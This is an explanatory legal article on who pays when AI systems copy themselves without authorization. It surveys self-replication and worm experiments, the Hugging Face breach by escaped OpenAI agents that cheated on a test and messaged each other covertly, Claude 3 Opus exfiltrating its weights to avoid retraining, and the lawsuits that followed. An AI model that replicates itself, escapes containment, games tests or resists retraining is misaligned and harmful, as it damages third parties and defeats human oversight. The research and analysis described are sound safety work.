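# Liability of developers and deployers for AI systems that copy themselves without authorization

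## What unauthorized self-copying is and what the law asks about it

Unauthorized self-copying occurs when an AI system makes or starts a copy of itself that neither its developer nor its deployer permitted. The developer is the person or company that trains a model or substantially modifies it. The deployer is the person or company that puts a model to use, often one that somebody else made. A copy on a stranger's computer may keep running long after its developer learns of it, whereas harm from a faulty machine usually ends when its owner turns the machine off. If the copy breaks into a bank or disables a hospital's records, the people it injures will have to seek compensation from a human being or a company, because an AI system owns nothing and courts do not treat it as a person.

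### Weights, instances and escaped copies

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A computer that has loaded the weights and is producing output from them is running an instance of the model. One stored set of weights can serve thousands of instances at once. To do more than produce text, an instance needs another program, called a harness, which turns the model's output into commands for other software and feeds back the results. The model and harness together make up an agent.

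Some developers keep their models closed, which means the weights stay on the developer's own machines and customers send requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

An agent built on a closed model can multiply without the weights leaving the developer's servers. It starts more harnesses on whatever machines it can reach, and each harness sends its requests to those servers. Even if there are hundreds of agents, the developer still holds the only set of weights and can stop them all by refusing the requests. Once the weights themselves reach another machine, the copy can run without the developer's servers, so closing accounts or shutting down the developer's data center has no effect on it. "Copy" here means either a stored set of weights or a running instance. An *escaped* copy is one running on machines that neither the developer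 nor the deployer can control.

### What the tests have shown

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) breaks self-copying into four abilities: obtaining computing power, obtaining the model's weights, starting the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In its 2025 results, the best models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to start the model on new machines and keep access to them. The institute measured each ability separately and did not claim that a model with all four could complete the whole process.

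*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Palisade Research that combined hacking with replication. The researchers gave an agent a single prompt to break into a particular server on an isolated network and install a complete working system there, including weights, the software that runs them, and the harness. The server hosted a website with one simple security flaw. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

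| Model | Weights it was to copy | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open-weight) | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open-weight) | its own | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
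| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 0 of 47 |

Refusals were common for some models. GPT-5.4 declined 46 of its 82 runs, and over all 82 its rate is about 15%.

The middle column matters more for liability than the high figure beside it. The closed models never accessed their own weights, which an agent cannot reach merely by sending requests to the developer's servers. They installed a Qwen model that the researchers had placed on the starting machine. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a weak server and sets up a model there, not the rate at which Claude escapes. To escape, Claude would also have to get past Anthropic's own security, which nobody tested.

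The open-weight models copied themselves, and their copies could copy again. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to three more, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers ended the experiment. In the more controlled version, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The servers had none of the defenses a real company would normally run, and each needed specialized processors with enough memory for the model. The prompt also named the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers that are reachable and vulnerable.

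A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by copying itself. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one around an open-weight model and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common real-world security weaknesses. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, about 62% of the network. Machines without enough computing power to run the model held only the harness and sent their requests to infected machines that could run it. Customers of a closed model also send their requests to other machines, but the company that runs the model can refuse them, and no company could do that here.

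Anthropic's October 2026 tests used much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimated that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the two main experiments. In one, the researchers split a model of 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran slowly. In the other, they planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not combine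 them. The researchers estimated from past progress that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, the result has the same limit as Palisade's closed-model runs, in which one model did the copying but the weights it copied were another model's. The researchers had conceded much of this. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) notes that they called the results an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The tests are fair evidence that hardware will not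 confine small models for long, but weaker evidence about how fast any model would spread against real defenses.

In all three projects, the agents were following instructions to spread. Whether a model would do so uninstructed seems to depend heavily on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. Air and colleagues also cite a finding by Zhang and others that more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. But UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025.

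As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an escaped copy outside a test. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, from May, an outside expert knew of no case in the wild. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes agents that escaped their test environments into real systems over the summer, including the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but it mentions no copied weights. *Progress Report* (2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, judges it plausible that agents AI companies use in-house could have launched a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents working on its own without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. Such agents could run on the company's own machines, without any weights leaving the company.

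The lack of a documented case is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders see little of what AI agents do. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites in September. Much of it remains unconfirmed, and for most of the sites nobody could tell which company's agents had been there. OpenAI had acknowledged one site.

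### Four cases

Four invented cases separate the situations that a court or regulator might face.

*Case A.* While a developer is testing a closed model before release, the model copies its weights to a rented server outside the company and starts running there. This is an escaped copy in the full sense, and no customer is involved. This case has the least direct experimental support, since no closed model in Palisade's tests copied its own weights.

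*Case B.* A user downloads an open-weight model and tells it to spread. The user later shuts down the original, but the copies on other people's machines keep running. The user is the deployer. The developer published the model and may never have heard of the user. Palisade's run across four machines is close to this case, except that the researchers owned the experiment and could end it.

*Case C.* A company sells a bookkeeping service built on another company's closed model. Its agent, behind schedule on a client's books, starts dozens of extra instances in the client's cloud account, which run up a large bill and overwrite some records. Nobody permitted the extra instances, so this is unauthorized self-copying. Only the harnesses run in the client's account, while the weights stay with the developer, which can cut off the instances within minutes of learning about them. This matters for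 any statute that applies only to models in a developer's control.

*Case D.* Strangers find the copy from case A, retrain it for their own purposes and pass it on. Years later it does serious harm. The strangers have substantially modified the model, which makes them developers too, but the victims may be unable to find them. The victims can still sue the company that lost the weights, which will argue that the model that harmed them is no longer its own.

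### The legal vocabulary

A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. If the claim succeeds, the court usually orders the defendant to pay *damages*, a sum meant to put the claimant, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in without the wrong.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant in case A would have to show what a careful developer would have done to isolate the test, that this developer did less, and that this failure caused the injury.

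Under *strict liability*, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Courts and legislatures apply this rule only to particular kinds of activity, and the textbook example is blasting with explosives.

*Product liability* makes manufacturers, and often importers and sellers, liable for harm caused by defective products. The claim focuses on the product's condition, and in many legal systems the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. Product liability is hard to apply to case A because the developer had not yet supplied the model to anyone. In case B the developer had supplied it, though possibly free of charge.

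A *statutory duty* comes from legislation. A legislature might require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running. A regulator could then fine a company that lacked this ability, even if nobody had been hurt. Whether victims could also sue over the breach would depend on the statute.

These rules serve two purposes. Compensation is meant to get money to victims after the harm, while deterrence is meant to make the developer take more care beforehand because it may have to pay. Some invented figures help to distinguish the two. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year that one of its models escapes and does serious harm, and that better containment, meaning the barriers between a model and outside machines, would lower the chance to 0.2%. The harm is either $1 billion or $500 billion, and the developer can pay $50 billion with all its assets and insurance.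 For scale, NotPetya, a 2017 worm that involved no AI, caused over $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to Guan and colleagues.

Containment lowers the yearly risk by 0.8 percentage points. If the harm would be $1 billion, containment prevents an average of 0.008 × $1 billion = $8 million of harm a year. If the harm would be $500 billion, it prevents an average of $4 billion a year. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a financial reason to spend up to those amounts on containment, which is how liability is meant to deter harm. The developer could fully compensate victims of the smaller harm, but victims of the larger one would receive at most 10% of their losses, whichever legal rule they won under.

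A policy can also achieve one purpose without the other. A public fund that promptly compensated every victim in full might not make developers any more careful, while a fine paid to the treasury could make them more careful without compensating victims.

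## Negligence: what a victim would have to prove

Anyone harmed by an escaped copy could sue its developer for negligence under existing law. The claimant would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

Suppose the copy that escapes during testing in case A breaks into a hospital's network and wipes its records. A patient suffers a severe reaction because her doctors cannot look up her allergies. The hospital spends $3 million restoring its systems. A nearby pharmacy, whose computers still work, loses two weeks of business because the hospital cannot issue prescriptions. All three suffered losses from the same escape, but their chances in court differ greatly. The rules below are mainly those of US courts, particularly in California, where the first lawsuits over escaped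 agents are under way.

### Duty

US courts generally hold that people whose own conduct creates a risk of physical harm owe reasonable care to those they endanger. They are more reluctant to hold someone responsible for failing to stop a danger someone else created. The developer in case A would therefore argue that the model did the damage and the company merely failed to prevent it. That argument looks weak, since the developer trained the model, decided to test it and built the environment it escaped from.

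English judges faced a similar argument in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970). Boys from a youth detention center escaped from an island camp at night while their officers slept. They took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the officers could owe a duty to the owners of yachts moored nearby, because the officers had control of the boys and a stolen boat was the obvious way off the island. Part of the reasoning depended on how close the yachts were. A court could not use distance to limit the duty in case A, because a copy with an internet connection can try to reach any connected computer in the world.

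California courts can exempt a category of conduct from the ordinary duty of care after weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm is and how much of a burden the duty would impose. They probably would not do so in the injured patient's case. The pharmacy lost only money, and the huge number of possible claimants is a bigger obstacle to its claim than to the patient's.

### Breach and the Hand formula

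A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its place. The best-known attempt to put this into numbers comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's obligation depended on the cost of the precaution, the probability that the barge would break away, and the loss if it did. In its modern form, the Hand formula requires a precaution when

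B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ the probability of harm without it, P₁ the probability with it, and L the size of the loss.

In the running example, better containment lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%. This prevents an average of $8 million in harm a year if an incident would cause $1 billion in harm, and $4 billion a year if it would cause $500 billion. If the containment costs $20 million a year, a developer that goes without it is not negligent in the first case but plainly negligent in the second. The cost of containment equals the average harm it prevents when an incident would cause $2.5 billion in harm.

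The developer cannot know in advance which harm an escape would do, so L must be an average weighted by probability. If one harmful escape in a hundred would cost $500 billion and the rest $1 billion, the average loss is about $6 billion, and containment reduces expected losses by about $48 million a year. Containment is worth its price once the chance that a harmful escape causes the larger loss exceeds about 0.3%. Breach in case A could therefore depend largely on how seriously a reasonable developer should have taken an unlikely disaster.

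No one has reliable figures for these probabilities, and judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, rather than giving them a formula. In practice, the claimant picks a precaution that the developer skipped and argues that its burden was small compared with the harm it would have prevented. The developer can respond that the burden was larger. Companies run these tests partly to find dangerous abilities before they release a model, and a more restrictive test environment may make the results less informative. That loss counts toward B along with the money. This argument is weaker if the precaution was to halt a test for a few days after an alarm.

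Developers will also say that they did what their competitors do. Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a gale off New Jersey after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. Hand held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, because an entire industry can be slower to adopt a safeguard than ordinary prudence requires. Custom tends to count for more against a developer, because one that did less than its rivals would find it hard to explain why. A company's failure to follow its own safety policy is also evidence of carelessness, though not conclusive.

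### Causation and the model's own act

The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. They must first show whose copy it was, which may be hard. When volunteers traced likely agent activity on websites in September 2026, it was hard to establish whose agents were involved for most of the sites.

The victim must then show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which US civil courts require to be more likely than not. In the running example, better containment would have prevented eight in ten of the harmful escapes that happen without it, which is enough. A weaker measure that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% would have prevented only four in ten. A victim who could point to nothing better would lose, even if the measure cost almost nothing and the developer was careless to skip it.

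Courts also limit liability to foreseeable harm, a requirement that US lawyers treat as part of *proximate cause*. The general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but its details need not be. In a standard illustration, a man hands a loaded gun to a child. He is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on a playmate's toe, because the risk of a bruised toe is not what made his conduct careless. If the developer in case A was testing how well its model could hack, the obvious risk of poor containment was that the model would break into other people's computers. The attack on the hospital was a harm of that kind, and the patient's injury follows from it because doctors depend on records. The developer would have a better argument if the copy had telephoned a stranger, posed as her grandson and persuaded her to hand over her savings.

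Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, doubts that courts can use foreseeability this way for agents. A developer cannot predict which of many possible sequences of steps an agent will take, so a court that calls the result foreseeable may be applying a legal fiction after the event. Other scholars reply that courts can define the foreseeable risk more generally, because developers know that models sometimes pursue unintended goals. Yao accepts that this is enough to establish some duty of care, but not to divide fault among several parties. That objection hardly affects case A, which has no customer or deployer to share the blame. The general approach is also closer to how courts already treat people, whose precise misdeeds are no easier to predict.

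Even when the harm was foreseeable, the developer may argue that the model's unexpected act came between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Courts call an event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability a *superseding cause*. An event usually does not qualify if it is what the precaution should have guarded against. The boys' theft of the yacht did not excuse the sleeping officers, even though the boys were humans making their own choices. An AI model is not a legal person, so its act should excuse the developer even less. Strangers who retrain a stolen copy, as in case D, give the developer a stronger argument, because courts more readily treat a deliberate human act as superseding.

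California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, limits the defenses available to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant cannot argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Yao describes this as a ban on autonomy as a standalone defense. A developer may still offer evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm or that its conduct did not cause it. Defendants will presumably recast many of their autonomy arguments as claims of unforeseeability, and judges will have to distinguish the two.

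### Recoverable damage

The patient can recover her medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain. The pharmacy will probably recover nothing from the developer, however careless the developer was. Under the *economic loss rule*, a claimant who has suffered no bodily injury or property damage generally cannot recover financial losses in negligence.

California's Supreme Court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles lasted about four months and displaced thousands of households. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. The court ruled that they could not recover these losses in negligence, largely because it saw no workable limit on such claims. When a business loses trade, its suppliers and staff lose money too. Courts make exceptions where the two sides have a special relationship,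 as when a building contractor's delay harms the tenant the work was meant to benefit. The developer in case A has no such relationship with the pharmacy, or with almost anyone else its model might harm.

The hospital's position is less certain. Its machines still work, but the records are gone. US courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data counts as physical damage to property. If it does, the hospital can claim the $3 million. If not, it is in much the same position as the pharmacy, except that it may be able to sue under a computer intrusion statute. A client in case C can also sue the bookkeeping company for breach of contract, whereas the victims of an escaped copy will usually have no contract with the developer.

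Intrusions into computers mostly cause financial loss, so the rule may sharply reduce deterrence. Suppose that four-fifths of a $1 billion harm is purely financial and nobody can recover it in negligence. The developer would then expect to pay only $200 million, and better containment would save it an average of 0.008 × $200 million = $1.6 million a year, while saving society $8 million. A developer that considered only its liability would spend at most $1.6 million a year on that containment.

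### The Hugging Face incident

The closest real event happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to do so. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

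*OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a complaint by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which estimates that about 700 agents took part in the breach and about 1,200 used a hidden channel to communicate. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. OpenAI says they also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets there.

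The Record reported that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. None of these accounts mentions a bodily injury.

OpenAI does not list model weights among the things its agents took. The agents came from tests that OpenAI had started, and the company could stop them by shutting those tests down. The agents therefore escaped a test environment, but no copy of the model escaped. The incident resembles case A in its setting and case C in that the developer could end it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company later quarantined the research model's weights.

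The warnings make the incident useful for thinking about breach. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet when they should not have |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; staff on call traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop the run |
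| July 4–5 | Agent activity put a shared software service out of action; investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 8–9 | Agents reached the internet again, through a flaw that nobody had known about |

A claimant would argue that a reasonable company would have stopped the run on June 27, or waited longer before resuming on July 7. Either precaution would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat. Causation would be fairly easy to show, because the agents could not have broken into any systems while the test was halted.

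OpenAI would have a serious answer, since it did respond in early July and the flaw its agents used next was new. According to its report, the people leading that response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response, but a jury must judge the company by what it could have known at the time.

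The claimant's reply seems stronger. The test rewarded models for finding unknown flaws, and agents had already exploited weaknesses in the same service in May and June, so OpenAI should have expected another exploit. It would not help OpenAI much that the warnings reached a team but not the leaders who needed them, because the law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. However, the claimant could not use OpenAI's security improvements after July to prove negligence, because California's rules of evidence bar using precautions taken after an event for that purpose.

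Damage would be the hardest element for Hugging Face to prove. Its known losses are mainly the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring systems. These losses raise the same uncertainty about data and property as the hospital's claim. Hugging Face's own security flaws might also reduce any award.

Other developers have had similar incidents. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three other organizations during testing, that a Meta model reached the internet through a "misconfiguration" and hacked another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure. These cases might help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than the industry's, but they also make it difficult for any developer to argue that a future escape was unforeseeable.

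Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker that the companies might be compared to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. This is a negligence argument because it faults the owner for not locking the cage. An actual tiger owner would be liable even with a good lock, because US common law imposes strict liability on people who keep wild animals.

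### The lawsuits

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims against a business for practices that violate another law. The other law here is the state's computer crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing computer systems without permission. LASST relies on AB 316 to answer the objection that the agents did the hacking on their own. It says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. Constantin reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorized access to computer systems and does not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

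California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it missed or ignored warnings before the July attack.

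The state claims that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that unreasonably endangers the community at large, and that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, lists the remedies: an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty losses of control at one violation each would come to $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, but the total could be far higher if each misled user counted separately.

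OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Four advocacy groups filed a third suit on November 12, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same business law and again seeks an injunction. In early December, LASST's case was less than ten weeks old and California's was less than three weeks old, so both were far from trial and their allegations were still unproved.

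A victory in any of these suits would not establish that a developer must pay the people its escaped agents harm. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law can obtain injunctions and sometimes the return of money, but not damages. No court has to decide how much Hugging Face lost, whether better containment would have prevented the losses, or whether the economic loss rule bars recovery for them. LASST's main argument also depends on knowing access to a computer, and a company can be careless about what its agents do without knowingly accessing anyone's computer.

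California's nuisance claim comes closest to negligence, because the court may have to decide whether OpenAI's testing created an unreasonable risk. If the court found after a trial that it did, later claimants might be able to prevent OpenAI from disputing that finding. A settlement would produce no such finding, but documents from the case could still help them.

Other claimants are already suing OpenAI for negligence, but over what ChatGPT said to its users. Two of the ten counts in Florida's complaint allege negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a private claim that the chatbot fed a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. Those cases may clarify what care an AI company owes to strangers, but they involve a product the company had released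 and a person who used it. Hugging Face could bring a claim much closer to case A. It is not a party to LASST's suit, and it has worked with OpenAI on the investigation since July.

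## Strict liability: the existing doctrines and the proposals

If AI developers were strictly liable, as a tiger's owner is, the injured patient in case A would not need to identify a precaution the developer skipped or argue about its cost. Whether to adopt such a rule is a core dispute over AI agents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

Under strict liability, the patient would still have to prove that this developer's model wiped the records, that the missing records caused her reaction, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California could sue OpenAI because the state knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. An agent that had copied itself to a rented server and paid the rent with its own cryptocurrency might have no traceable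 owner, which would leave its victims with nobody to sue even under strict liability.

### Reservoirs and wild animals

Under *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes, and whose use of the land is out of the ordinary, keeps it there at their own risk. A mill owner in Lancashire had hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors failed to block disused mine shafts beneath the site, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he himself had not been careless.

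The wording seems to fit case A, but English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated it as part of the law that protects land, so it does not cover personal injury. The patient would lose, and the hospital would have to show damage to its premises. The dangerous thing must also leave the defendant's land. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an inspector hurt by an explosion inside a munitions factory lost for that reason. A court might accept that weights copied to a rented server have left the developer's premises. That would be harder to argue for the Hugging Face breach, because no weights are known to have left OpenAI's machines. A stranger's deliberate act is also a defense, which would help the developer in case D.

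The rules on animals are closer to what a victim of an escaped copy would want. They appear in the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of US case law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow. The keeper of a wild animal must pay for physical injuries it causes, as long as they result from a danger typical of the species. Liability usually continues after the animal escapes. The Second Restatement makes an exception for an animal that returns to the wild where its species is native, so the exception would not cover a tiger that escapes in California.

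The common law treats dogs differently, making the keeper strictly liable only after having reason to know that the particular dog is dangerous. A model that has already escaped from a test environment, or scored well on its developer's hacking evaluations, resembles a dog that has bitten before. But these rules are more useful to a claimant as analogies than as law, since no judge is likely to classify a model as an animal.

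### Abnormally dangerous activities

US courts turned *Rylands* into a broader rule about activities. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- how high the risk of harm to people, land or belongings is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
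- whether the place is unsuitable for it;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge, not the jury, weighs these factors together, and a claimant need not win on all of them. Suppose the activity is training and testing a model that can copy itself.

In the running example, a 0.2% yearly chance of a harmful escape remains after better containment. Under the commentary to section 520, a small probability can count as a high risk when the possible harm is enormous, as with a nuclear explosion. If five developers each ran this risk for ten years, the chance of at least one harmful escape would be about 9.5%. The developer has a stronger argument about the type of harm, because the Restatement is concerned with injury to people and damage to property. The Hugging Face breach, for example, is not known to have injured anyone.

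Courts have given particular weight to whether care can eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad sued the company that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability because careful maintenance and inspection would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. OpenAI could make the same argument about the July breach. A claimant who argues that OpenAI should have stopped the run on June 27 also implies that ordinary care would have prevented the breach. Claimants may plead negligence and strict liability in the alternative, but each argument weakens the other. The best evidence that care cannot eliminate the risk is that OpenAI's agents found a new flaw within two days of the tests resuming, but a skeptical judge would ask why the test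 machines had any route to the internet.

Whether an activity is a matter of common usage depends on how a court describes it. Using AI is common, but Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes frontier development as dominated by a handful of companies. California precedent favors the narrower description. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), an exterminator's poison gas spread through a commercial building and made a worker seriously ill. The state's Supreme Court held the exterminator strictly liable, reasoning that fumigation was a specialized business with relatively few practitioners, even if they all used the gas. This argument would be much weaker against someone who fine-tunes a small open-weight model, because thousands of people do that.

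Location mattered for dangers such as blasts and floods because a remote site could make them harmless. A data center in the desert is no safer a place to test an AI system that can copy itself than one in San Francisco if both have the same internet connection. The nearest equivalent to location is the network, so a judge could treat a test on connected machines as a test in the wrong place.

The remaining factor, value to the community, is the one that most favors the developer. The developer can point out that its models have medical and scientific uses, and that testing for dangerous abilities protects the public if the test goes well.

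Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) drops place and value as separate factors. Under it, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. This test helps the claimant in case A, who no longer has to argue about the benefits of AI. It works against the claimant in case B, because the harm there depends on a user who told the model to spread. The publisher of an open-weight model would rely on US decisions about handguns, since courts have generally refused to treat making or selling them as abnormally dangerous, partly because the harm comes from the people who fire them.

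A claim based on these tests is therefore arguable in case A, but a judge could easily reject it because courts have mostly reserved the category for physical activities such as blasting and storing explosives. Section 20 also covers only physical harm, so the pharmacy that lost two weeks of business would recover nothing here either, and the hospital would face the same argument over whether lost data is damaged property.

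### Whether to run the project at all

The main economic argument for strict liability concerns the risk that remains after a developer has done everything a court would require. The economist Steven Shavell set it out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Anyone who does something risky makes two choices: how carefully to do it, and how much of it to do. Suppose a developer runs n projects. Let V be their total value to the developer, c the cost of reasonable care on each, and h the average harm each still causes despite that care. If nobody else benefits, society gains

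V − n × (c + h)

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so its own profit follows the same formula and it has a reason to choose the number of projects that is best for everyone. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes its victims nothing, and its profit is

V − n × c

The remaining harm, h, has disappeared from its accounts. It will take the right precautions on each project but run too many projects.

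With the report's figures, better containment still leaves a 0.2% chance each year of $500 billion in harm, or $1 billion a year in expected harm. Suppose the project is worth $600 million a year to the developer after containment costs. Under negligence, the developer goes ahead and gains $600 million a year, while other people bear the $1 billion in expected harm. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay the full $500 billion would expect to lose $400 million a year and would stop the project.

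Negligence law could reach the same result in principle. Abandoning the project costs $600 million and prevents an average of $1 billion in harm, so going ahead would be negligent under the Hand formula. But claimants seldom ask juries to decide whether a project should have gone ahead. They point to specific lapses, such as a missing lock or an ignored alarm. Shavell assumed that courts could not work out how much of an activity people ought to undertake. For a frontier model, a court would have to estimate the value of a whole research program.

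Precautions that outsiders do not know about raise a similar problem. Suppose the developer's engineers think of a safeguard that would cost $50 million a year, halve the remaining risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, and prevent an average of $500 million in harm. If no claimant could discover or explain it, a developer facing only negligence claims would have no financial reason to install it, but a solvent developer facing strict liability would. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues along these lines for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in 2027. A negligence claimant must show that the developer failed to take a particular precaution, and nobody yet knows one that makes advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still impose a large risk on strangers.

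The strongest reason to treat AI differently from the leaking tank car seems to be that juries have no established standard for judging a developer's precautions. Railroads have long known how to inspect a valve, so a jury can compare what a shipper did with accepted practice. Methods for containing AI agents are changing too quickly for that, and developers know more about them than any court does.

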